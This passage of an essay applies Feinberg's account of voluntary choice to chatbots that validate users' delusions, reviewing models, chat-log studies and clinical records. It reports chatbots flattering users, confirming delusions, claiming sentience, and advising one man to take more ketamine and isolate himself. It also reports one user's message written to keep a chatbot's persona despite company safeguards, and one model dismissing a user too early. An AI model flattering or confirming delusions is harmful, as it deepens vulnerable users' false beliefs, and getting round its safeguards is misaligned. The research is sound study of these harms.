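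Feinberg compared Baldwin with a man whose nephew comes to stay, finds white powder in a kitchen cupboard and reluctantly reports it. Neither host chose to let in an informer. Feinberg considered the view that their invitations were equally non-voluntary, because what counts is how mistaken a person is and how much the mistake influenced him, "no matter how that belief was caused". Courts might still treat the police more harshly by requiring a higher degree of voluntariness in cases of fraud. On this view, the deceiver's intention affects what he is permitted to do, but not how voluntary the choice was.

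Feinberg also saw a difference between the hosts. The uncle was wrong about what his nephew would do, while Baldwin was wrong about who his guest was. Feinberg needed this distinction because nearly everyone has mistaken expectations about the future. If a woman marries a man expecting money and children and gets neither, she still married him voluntarily. A chatbot user is more like Baldwin than like the bride. He thinks he is consulting something that weighs his ideas, but it is biased in their favour. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes accepts the risk of a wrong answer, but not the risk that the mistakes will mostly favour what he already thinks.

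An innocent party can also benefit from a defective choice. Suppose someone threatens a woman into accepting a business proposal, and the man who made it knows nothing about the threat. Feinberg held that her consent is defective but that punishing the man would be unjust. By the same reasoning, a company's good intentions may reduce its blame, and perhaps its legal liability, without making its users' choices any more voluntary.

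False beliefs reduce voluntariness by different amounts. Feinberg asked how large a part the belief played in the person's reasons, and whether it promised a benefit or warned of something terrible. A patient who agrees to a treatment because her doctor falsely claims that she will die without it chooses much less voluntarily than one who agrees because her doctor falsely claims that it will improve her skin. The first patient's choice is even less voluntary if the doctor forges journal articles to make the warning credible.

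By this ranking, a chatbot that confirms a user's fear of being poisoned does more damage to his choices than one that praises his bad poems. Chatbots have also produced something like the forged articles. *Characterizing the spiral* describes a man who asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT's reply listed supposed references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

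*Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance* argues that false beliefs can undermine a person's consent but never her autonomy. If so, the Danish man was autonomous when he asked ChatGPT about the Herd. But this would not help a company whose chatbot had harmed him by agreeing with him, because its defence would be that he had consented, and false beliefs can undermine consent.

### A perfect reasoner and a truthful chatbot

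On Feinberg's account, a chatbot's agreement could make a choice less voluntary by causing a mistake. The account does not settle whether agreement does cause mistakes, or whether it would mislead even a careful person. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied both questions with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who adjusts their confidence in each belief by exactly as much as new evidence warrants.

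In their example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and they are in fact safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that this is the opinion she voices.
2. The chatbot collects two new facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports what she has just written.
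4. She revises her confidence, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

The sycophantic chatbot has no view about vaccines and no plan to convince her of anything. In one version of the model it can invent facts, and in a stricter version it can report only true ones.

The stricter version is more surprising, and we can work through it using Chandra and colleagues' numbers. Any given fact has a 60% chance of being reassuring if vaccines are safe, but only a 40% chance if they are dangerous. An alarming fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so each one she hears should multiply the odds of danger by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, one alarming fact raises her confidence that vaccines are dangerous to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. A reassuring fact moves her back one step.

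Now suppose that the chatbot is always sycophantic but never lies. If she voices doubts about vaccines, it reports an alarming fact whenever at least one of the two facts is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. If she voices trust, it reports an alarming fact only when both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. At the start she is equally likely to voice either opinion, so the chance that she hears something alarming is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she leans towards believing vaccines are dangerous, she voices doubts more often, and so the chatbot reports alarming facts more often.

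| Alarming facts heard, minus reassuring ones | Her confidence that vaccines are dangerous | Chance the next fact is alarming, from the truthful sycophant | The same chance, from an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% | 40% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% | 40% |
| 12 | 99% | 64% | 40% |

Once her confidence passes about 71%, the next fact is more likely to alarm than reassure her, and her false belief tends to grow. Three unlucky facts at the start are enough to take her past this point. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a similar pattern with different mathematics. In that model, beyond a critical threshold, flattery strengthens the user's original leaning, and opinion can switch between two opposed interpretations, one of them delusional.

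Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven degrees of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies misled significantly more users than an impartial one did. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but not to the impartial level. They also tried a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that done by inventing facts.

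They then let the user know that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimate how much from its replies. This helped a great deal. If she knew that a truthful chatbot always looked for agreeable facts, an alarming fact that agreed with her should multiply her odds by only about 1.3. A reassuring fact should count for much more than usual, because the chatbot would report it only if it had nothing agreeable to offer. Yet she was still misled more often than by an impartial chatbot, at least when the sycophancy was moderate. When the chatbot invented facts in most of its replies, she noticed and stopped trusting it. A sycophantic chatbot that told the truth was harder to detect, and it did more damage to a suspicious user than one that lied.

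Chandra and colleagues compare this last result to a prosecutor who can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows his strategy, but the effect is limited. Averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thinks possible, a user who reasons perfectly and understands how her evidence reaches her can end up 99% sure of a falsehood no more than about one time in a hundred. The large effects all come from the user who wrongly thinks the chatbot is impartial. She reasons perfectly from a false belief about her source, the same kind of mistake Baldwin made about his guest.

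The model also seems to fit some delusions better than others. Its user starts out thinking the belief is as likely to be true as false, but few people start out that unsure about whether they belong to a secret movement as old as the universe. Someone who started at one in a million would need to hear 46 more confirming facts than contrary ones to reach 99%, and she would hardly ever voice the belief. So the model explains how agreement could turn a half-belief into a certainty, but not where the half-belief came from. In the Danish man's case, it may have come from his stress and rising mood.

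An ideal reasoner may not be the hardest person to mislead, although Chandra and colleagues assume so when they call their results an upper bound on how well people could resist. A man who never changes his mind because of anything on a screen is a much worse reasoner, but he is immune to the spiral. Their user also hears about vaccines only from the chatbot, whereas most people have friends, doctors and newspapers as well, although heavy users may come to rely on these less.

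### What nineteen people's chat logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some logs came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, which supports people in this position. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a message might do, such as expressing a delusion or claiming that the chatbot has feelings, and used Google's Gemini 3 to apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its coding matched that of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

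They found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The average per participant was over 70%. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or his ideas, and in 3.6% it claimed that other people admired him. About one in six or seven user messages showed delusional thinking. All the users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was.

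The 80% figure is less damning than it sounds, because the codes for sycophancy cover more than validation. The second most common code, at 36.3% of messages, was summarising what the user had written to signal understanding. A nurse who follows the NHS Scotland guidance does much the same thing without agreeing with the delusion. But the researchers also noticed that chatbots often followed such a summary by telling users that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. That is validation in the narrow sense, and it resembles what happened to the Danish man.

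Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, suggest how this could affect someone's grip on reality. We keep our sense of what is real partly by sharing a world with other people. A chatbot seems to provide this because it answers, remembers and appears to take an interest, so a user can feel in touch with a common world while his own becomes more and more private. They call this "existential drift". So besides mistaking the chatbot's agreement for good support, the user believes he has talked his idea over with somebody.

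However, these logs can't show that chatbots cause delusions. Moore and colleagues recruited people who already blamed a chatbot for harming them, and excluded logs with no sign of delusions. A chatbot might have been just as agreeable to thousands of users who stayed well. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, most messages came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations between chatbots and a simulated user, and found GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in their GPT-5 logs, but had too few of those conversations to compare the two models.

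Vulnerable people may also seek out intense conversations. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and he pasted it into one conversation after another, improving it as he went. He was partly choosing the chatbot's influence on him, but he did so after a long series of sexual role-plays with it, which may have shaped what he wanted.

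### Who was influencing whom

If the users' delusions would have developed the same way whatever the chatbots wrote, the chatbots' agreement didn't make anyone's choices less voluntary. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether the chatbots' messages affected the delusions. They labelled each of the 390,447 messages in 19 people's chat logs by whether it endorsed a delusion. The chatbots did so in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs.

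Their statistical model contains four kinds of influence. A delusional message from either the user or the chatbot can make later delusional messages more likely, both from the same party and from the other. This effect fades at a rate that the model estimates from the data. When messages follow each other quickly, the effects add up because earlier ones have not yet faded.

The researchers fitted the model to the logs twice, once in full and once without the chatbot's influence on the user. The full version fitted far better. The chatbots' messages helped predict what users would write next, even after accounting for the users' own earlier messages.

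Users had a strong immediate effect on chatbots, but it halved within about half a turn. Chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users, which became the larger of the two after about two turns. Averaged over the conversations, the largest influence was that of chatbots on themselves. It roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot's message would endorse a delusion, whereas the chatbots' influence on users raised the odds by about half. A chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far, so once it has agreed that the Herd exists, its own agreement is part of what it responds to.

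The chatbots affected users' choices through their influence on users, which was only about as large as the influence of users' own earlier messages. This doesn't show that the chatbots were the main cause of what users came to believe. Their consistency matters because it kept them agreeing. A friend might tire of the subject or begin to have doubts, but a chatbot's first agreement made later ones more likely.

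The study has several weaknesses as evidence of cause and effect. Mehta and colleagues could not run an experiment, because inducing delusions in people would be unethical. They relied on the fact that causes come before their effects, but other things can produce the same order of events. If a user's mania grew worse over an evening, his messages might become more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote. When the AI model flagged a user's message as delusional, human raters agreed only two-thirds of the time, and a message does not show how firmly the user believed what he wrote. The two log studies also draw on largely the same small group of people, so they do not independently confirm each other. *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

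The evidence therefore makes it likely that a chatbot's agreement strengthens some delusions, but it is too weak to show this in any particular case. This matters because, under Feinberg's rule, a factor makes a choice less voluntary only if it explains the choice. If the Danish man would have gone to the parliament anyway, ChatGPT's agreement did not make that choice less voluntary, although his illness may have.

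### What follows if the chatbot was at fault

If a chatbot's agreement has made a user's choices less voluntary, the company begins to undo its own influence when the chatbot stops agreeing. Similarly, a shopkeeper who realises that she has sold a hiker a faulty map is not meddling if she runs after him to correct it. She owes him the correction, and he may still walk wherever he likes. Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice include knowing one's circumstances, and a chatbot that declines to agree helps to restore that knowledge.

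To make the user's choice fully voluntary again, the chatbot may have to do more than stop agreeing. In the vaccine model, a user who has become 99% sure of the falsehood and then switches to an impartial chatbot needs about 60 rounds, on average, to get back to even odds. She would recover much faster if she learned that the earlier chatbot had been choosing its facts to please her. A chatbot that has confirmed the Herd for a month should therefore tell the user that its earlier agreement was not based on any evidence. Just becoming vague about the Herd would be a poor correction, because it would leave a month of confirmation in the log.

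The same reasoning limits how far the chatbot may push in the opposite direction. If it reported only discouraging facts, a user with a strange but correct theory might become certain that it was false, just as a sycophantic chatbot can make a user certain of a false theory. The model's remedy is an impartial source that does not choose its facts according to what the user has just written. The chatbot can still contradict a belief when the evidence is against it, as it is with the Herd. But a company can't claim to restore the conditions of choice if it trains its chatbot to talk people out of unusual ideas in general.

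Modeling the user as an ideal reasoner also changes how we should think of her. Chandra and colleagues' user reasons correctly, but she is mistaken because of the evidence the chatbot has given her. Her case supports giving her better evidence, but not locking her account or alerting her family. The company can also act without judging her mental health, since it is correcting a fault in its own product.

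Real users may begin as she does and later become less able to reason. The accountant Eugene Torres had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut himself off from his family. By then the drug and the isolation could have impaired his reasoning, even if it was sound at the start. The Danish man's recovery also suggests that skewed evidence was not his only problem. His delusions began to weaken on the ward after doctors sedated him, while ChatGPT was still confirming them.

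One objection is that many people live among those who agree with them, and we don't usually call their decisions non-voluntary. An executive, for example, may hear nothing but praise from his staff. But he at least knows that his staff have reasons to please him, whereas many users don't know that a chatbot's agreement is biased too. If the executive truly had no idea and was about to stake his life on the praise, Feinberg's standard would count against his choice as well. Agreement undermines a choice only when it produces a mistake that is serious enough, given what is at stake.

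Some users know that their chatbot is flattering them. Torres came to suspect it, as did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and both continued anyway. Chandra and colleagues cite experiments in which some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others didn't mind it. One described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Someone who understands that the chatbot would agree with almost anything, and wants to hear it agree, is no longer mistaken about his source. If his choice to keep asking is non-voluntary, the reason must be his illness, not the chatbot's agreement.

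## Does validation harm the user, and does declining it help?

The fourth premise is that validation harms the user and that declining to validate prevents some of the harm. A soft paternalist needs both claims, because Feinberg protected even non-voluntary choices when they are safe. If a man believes he descends from Napoleon and only wants to chat about it in the evenings, nobody has a reason to interfere, even though his delusion may explain everything he writes.

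Harm from using a chatbot is different from harm caused by its agreement. A manic user who types until four in the morning loses sleep whether the chatbot agrees with him or argues. A proper test of whether agreement causes harm would compare deluded people whose chatbots agree with them to similar people whose chatbots don't. Nobody seems to have run one. Some researchers have studied what happened to users, and others what chatbots write.

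### What hospital records contain

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of Vanderbilt University Medical Center health records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". The researchers kept only the 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 patients had AI psychosis, 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and 28 had delusions about AI but no chatbot conversations mentioned in their notes.

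The raters also used Flathers and colleagues' four roles, and most often judged the chatbot to be an amplifier (18 of the 28 cases, 64.3%). In most of these patients, it seemed to reinforce distorted ideas they already had. The premise requires only this, since a chatbot can do harm by making an existing illness worse.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (60.7%) were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other two groups. This may be because a chatbot's agreement is most dangerous to people who are becoming ill for the first time and have not yet learned to distrust their delusions. It could also be because psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when people use chatbots a lot, or because doctors question new patients more thoroughly than those they have known for years. Most of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released the sycophantic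 GPT-4o, but by then many more people were using ChatGPT and doctors had more reason to ask about it.

The sample included only patients whose notes mentioned AI, so 28 out of 73 is not the share of all psychotic patients whom chatbots have harmed.

The Danish search started from a much larger group of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* presents it as evidence that chatbots may worsen mental illness, and Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, gives the details. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the patients' records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients and concluded that 38 of these patients had possibly been harmed. Delusions had worsened in only 11 of the 38. The harm involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six others and eating disorders in five.

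The same notes describe 32 patients who used chatbots for learning about their symptoms, informal talk therapy or company, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Helpful uses were therefore at least as common in the notes as harmful ones. This is a reason to prefer declining to validate over locking accounts, because locking a patient out also takes away whatever help he was getting.

Both searches probably missed many cases. Danish doctors do not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and Østergaard thinks his team saw only "the tip of the iceberg". More seriously, a doctor's note can't show what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that such evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions, but "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis".

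Clinicians also disagree about how often they see such patients. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who helped to write the typology of chatbots' roles, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of them after reading the news, but it never came. But Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises accounts that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists gave to The New York Times. One psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Clinicians who had seen such cases were probably more likely to talk to the newspaper, but both accounts could be accurate, because a problem can be rare in any one clinic and still affect many people across a country.

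### What users and families report

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, 95 by users and 90 by relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of them, and 50 of those described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Across all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% a job loss. Four described a death by suicide.

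Losses like these are serious enough for any soft paternalist. But everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had done harm, and nobody checked the accounts. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described a delusion. The form also had no question about validation, so a report that doesn't mention it is only weak evidence that there was none. We therefore can't tell from the 50 cases whether people whose chatbots agreed with them fared worse than the others.

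Some evidence supports Olisaeloka and colleagues' warning that people who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots more. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a standard questionnaire to identify those at higher risk of psychosis. This group was no more likely than the rest to have tried AI, but was more likely to use it intensively and to regard a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Between 13% and 31% of the higher-risk group, depending on the question, reported interactions related to delusions. Buck and Maheux couldn't tell whether chatbots did these young people good or harm overall.

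The chatbot's effect is just as hard to isolate in individual cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. She was taking a stimulant and an antidepressant, and had just had what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

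### How much proof a soft paternalist needs

None of this proves that validation harms people, but Feinberg's variable standard doesn't require proof, because it depends on how likely and how serious the harm is.

The risk varies greatly between users. It is close to zero for someone who asks in passing whether dreams can predict the future, but it was high for the Danish man in his last weeks before hospital, however much ChatGPT contributed to it. ChatGPT's agreement could have increased his risk by making him surer of the Herd, and its encouragement to keep his thoughts to himself could have kept him away from people who might have noticed sooner that he was ill.

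A reasonable suspicion of harm is enough to justify withholding agreement, because doing so interferes with nothing. Locking an account on the same suspicion takes away something valuable based on a causal claim that psychiatrists haven't settled. To justify that, a company needs better evidence than these records contain, or a particular user who is plainly in danger.

### What chatbots write to deluded users

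Evidence about chatbots' replies is much better, because researchers can test chatbots without putting anyone at risk. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) summarises a study by Elaine Shen and colleagues, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. The researchers wrote 79 prompts with signs of psychosis, such as suspicion, grandiosity or disorganised thought, and 79 neutral prompts of similar length and language. They sent each prompt to three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free product), and two clinicians rated how appropriate the 474 replies were.

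With the free product, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for psychotic prompts than for neutral ones. With GPT-5 Auto, they were nine times higher. Because these figures compare odds, bad replies from the free product were less than 43 times as common. If, hypothetically, 1% of its replies to neutral prompts had been poor, an odds ratio of 43 would mean that about 30% of its replies to psychotic prompts were poor.

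The comparison is a little unfair to the chatbots, since almost any sensible answer to a neutral question is appropriate. The rating also combined several criteria, including whether the chatbot recognised the psychosis, avoided reinforcing it, treated it as urgent and offered resources. A reply could score badly for not suggesting a doctor, even if it never agreed with the delusion. Shen and colleagues plan to rate these criteria separately. They also acknowledged that OpenAI had released at least two newer versions since their tests.

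In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real conversations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5. They took 589 extracts, each of up to 20 messages, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported harm. After each user message, they gave the conversation so far to one of these newer models and had it write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour.

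All the models tested did better than the chatbots in the original logs on "delusional" behaviour, a group of four codes that includes endorsing a delusion. Part of the improvement comes from selection, because the researchers had picked out some of the worst stretches of the logs. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate fell from 86% to 50%, though they knew of no change to its training. GPT-5.4's rate was still much lower, at 16%, while the rate for Grok 4.20 without its reasoning mode was about 70%.

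Chatbots with a low rate of agreement did not always show concern for the user. The next table gives the rates for the original chatbots and three of the models in Moore and colleagues' test. The last column covers extracts chosen for replies that discouraged self-harm or violence.

| Chatbot | Replies with "delusional" behaviour | Replies that discouraged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86% | 25% |
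| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 13% | 5% |

Qwen3.5-9B is slightly better than GPT-5.4 by the first measure, but it hardly ever discouraged users from hurting themselves or others. A company that trained its chatbot only to stop agreeing could end up with a chatbot like this.

Longer conversations made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before an extract, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user 41% of the time, up from 30%. Tests with short prompts probably make chatbots look safer than they are for the heaviest users, whose conversations run to thousands of messages.

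*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in 4,200 simulated conversations with 30 fictional users, built from 40 publicly reported cases. To separate the effect of a delusion from that of distress, each user appeared in two versions with the same level of distress, only one of which was deluded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%.

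Some chatbots were also less likely to direct distressed users to help if the users were deluded. During the most dangerous part of the conversation, when the user talked about self-harm, suicide or hurting others, OLMo-3-7B did so at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. When told to assess the user's distress before replying, the weaker models nearly always recognised it but still confirmed the delusion. They confirmed it less only when they were told to assess whether the user was deluded and given advice on how to respond. Even then, some models were bad at spotting delusions, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that contained one.

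After a chatbot accepted a deluded user's premises several times in a row, it became less likely to direct the user to help. This link did not appear for users without delusions. Sympathy for the user's feelings had the same modest effect in both groups, so kindness did not cause the problem. This supports the distinction clinicians draw between validating feelings and validating beliefs, at least as a description of chatbot behavior.

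*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots in conversations with simulated users who had various psychological problems. The most worrying replies went to users with psychosis and mania, and replies got worse as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better, except in the Grok family. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the results describe how chatbots behave under pressure more than how they usually behave.

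These studies all found that many chatbots confirm delusions and that the best recent ones seldom do. They don't cover the models released since, but GPT-5.5's results show that a company can build a chatbot that declines to confirm delusions. Those results don't show how the replies affect the person reading them. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how chatbots respond, and that finding out whether a given pattern of responses worsens psychosis would take studies of real people.

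### How clinicians respond to delusions

Researchers have not studied how users react to a chatbot that declines to validate a delusion, so the best available guide is how clinicians talk to deluded patients. They try not to collude with the delusion or bluntly contradict it. Aquilina and colleagues call this "non-collusive empathy", which includes acknowledging the patient's distress and turning the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* recommends the same approach for chatbots, and adds that they might offer another explanation for what the user has experienced.

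Clinicians have some evidence against blunt contradiction, though not much. In *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014) recorded five psychiatrists meeting 14 newly admitted patients and coded the psychiatrists' 296 statements about delusions. The psychiatrists most often asked what patients believed and why. They also asked how the belief made patients feel and what they had done about it, and sometimes questioned their logic or suggested that an event might have been a coincidence. According to the review *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, patients often became defensive when psychiatrists questioned their logic. With only 14 patients, the study can't show whether this did lasting harm, and a patient who gets defensive may still think about the question later.

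Many of the therapists in *It's not a life of war and conflict*, who treat patients against their will, similarly thought the most efficient approach to active psychosis was to listen to the delusions while helping with practical matters such as sleep and leisure. A chatbot could do something like this. It could have kept helping the Danish man with his thesis, asked whether he was sleeping, and declined to confirm the Herd whenever it came up.

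But asking patients to describe their delusions, as psychiatrists do, may not suit chatbots. A psychiatrist spends a few minutes on these questions to understand the illness, while a chatbot can keep asking them for hours. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* lists inviting users to elaborate on a delusion among dangerous chatbot behaviors. So a chatbot that never agreed with a belief might still help the user build it up by asking for more details.

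Clinicians also disagree about how to talk with patients about delusions, a question that *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* describes as controversial. Many psychiatrists have avoided discussing patients' beliefs for fear of making the beliefs worse, and have preferred to explain that they are symptoms of an illness. Patients often try hard to talk about their beliefs and expect an answer. The paper compares explaining a delusion as a symptom with an approach that treats such experiences as closer to normal. It tested both on "analogue patients", people who stand in for real ones, and measured their motivation for treatment rather than the strength of a delusion.

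Trials of psychotherapy are only loosely relevant, because a therapist offers far more than a refusal to agree. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which early psychotherapy substantially lowered the number of people who went on to develop psychosis, an encouraging sign that conversation can help at that stage.

### What a refusal might do to the user

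A refusal might make the user feel rejected, especially if he has nobody else to talk to. Sterna and colleagues sent 15 chatbots the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who goes from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to describe his state in clinical terms on the third day and advised him to stop or limit his conversations with it on 28 of the 30 days. The researchers also classed this as a failure, because the chatbot treated the user as a patient too early and sent him away.

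Two versions of GPT-5.1 eventually recognised that the user was unwell and stayed supportive, but never advised him to step back from the chatbot. The researchers also counted this as a failure, because the chatbot acted as though its help were enough. Claude Opus 4.5 was warm and advised him to step back. Four other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognised that he was unwell. The four psychology students who rated the replies agreed poorly on emotional support, so the differences in warmth are uncertain. Because the user was fictional, the results don't show which chatbot would help a real user most.

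Aquilina and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two safest chatbots in their study. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both almost always avoided confirming the delusion, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings, which suggests that a chatbot can disagree without being cold.

A refusal might also make a user more suspicious. Someone who thinks the government controls the media could take a chatbot's sudden reluctance as proof that the government controls the chatbot too. This worry applies mainly to persecutory delusions. Grandiose beliefs were more common in Morrin and colleagues' reports, and it is less clear how a refusal would reinforce those. A man who thinks he has a world-changing theory might simply be disappointed.

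A user might also learn to hide what he believes. The Danish man worked out what to tell his doctors to be discharged, and a user could do this more easily with a chatbot, for example by calling his delusion a novel. In Moore and colleagues' study, the larger Qwen3.5 model's reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play, even though the user had meant it seriously.

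Finally, he might move to a chatbot that agrees with him, which is easy because models differ so much. If he left GPT-5.5 for one of the small open models in Aquilina and colleagues' study, he would go from a chatbot that almost never confirmed a delusion to one that did so more than half the time. Nobody knows how many users would switch. Some would probably give up, or be annoyed at first and then wonder why the first chatbot had disagreed.

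Ms A's later history is the closest thing to a real test of declining validation, and it is discouraging. Months after doctors stabilised and discharged her following her first episode, she developed delusions again and returned to hospital. She had been using ChatGPT again, though she found the upgraded version "much harder to manipulate", according to a MedPage Today article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025). So a less agreeable chatbot did not prevent a relapse. It may have made the relapse milder or slower, or made no difference.

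These risks give a chatbot good reason to decline carefully, but little reason to agree. It can stay friendly while disagreeing, so that the user feels less rejected, and explain openly why it won't confirm the belief, so that he is less likely to become suspicious. An open explanation is also the response least like interference. If he leaves for a more agreeable chatbot, he is roughly where he would have been had the first one agreed with him, but the first company has not added to the harm. Patients can also help decide in advance how a chatbot should respond. The doctors who treated the patient with substance-induced mania suggest discussing a plan that limits access to chatbots during acute illness. A patient who agreed to such a plan while well would have consented to it, just like a user who instructs his chatbot in advance.

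### When a delusion is a comfort

A more basic objection to declining validation is that a delusion may do the user some good. Philosophers who follow Lisa Bortolotti call an irrational belief "epistemically innocent" if it brings a significant benefit to the believer as a knower, such as new knowledge or a better understanding of the world, that he could not get another way. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may feel, with mounting dread, that everything around him has a meaning he can't grasp. A delusion gives him a false explanation, but it may calm him enough to pay attention to other things again.

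*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) applies the idea to people who say that a chatbot is conscious. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind this statement, ranging from disbelief to delusion. Some people don't believe it, such as a company that, to sell a product, hints that its chatbot has feelings. Others pretend for fun, as with a cartoon character, or half believe it. Peters concludes that some of these attitudes are harmless and a few irrational ones are epistemically innocent, but that many people are to blame for holding them.

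His distinctions matter here because belief in conscious AI was the most common theme among the deluded people in Morrin and colleagues' reports, found in 47 of 102. Many other people use the same words about a chatbot without being deluded or coming to any harm. If a woman enjoys talking to a companion character as though it were alive, and knows that it may not be, refusing to play along doesn't protect her from any harm.

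Epistemic innocence gives some reason for caution with deluded people, but less than it seems, because the benefit comes from having the belief, and a chatbot that declines to confirm a belief does not take it away. A man whose delusion explains his dread can keep that explanation. The objection is stronger against a chatbot that tries to argue him out of it, especially if it offers nothing in its place.

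For a delusion to be epistemically innocent, its benefit must also be unavailable by other means. A frightened user may mainly want someone to take his fear seriously, and a chatbot can do that without agreeing about its cause. A belief that calms someone in the first week may have led him to lose his job and friends by the tenth. The case for epistemic innocence is strongest for delusions that stay small, which Feinberg would leave alone anyway.

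Comfort counts directly under Feinberg's standard. If a delusion consoles someone, any harm from confirming it is smaller on balance, so a company needs a stronger reason to interfere. A widow who believes her husband visits her at night, but otherwise lives as she always has, gains comfort and risks little. A chatbot doesn't need to tell her she is mistaken. It can ask about her husband and say nothing about whether the visits are real unless she sincerely asks what it thinks.

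### The missing experiment

Researchers have scored tens of thousands of chatbot replies to deluded or simulated users, but apart from a few cases such as Ms A's, they have hardly studied what happens to real people when a chatbot declines to validate their delusions. Petrova reports that Østergaard wants controlled experiments on how different chatbot behaviours affect patients' symptoms.

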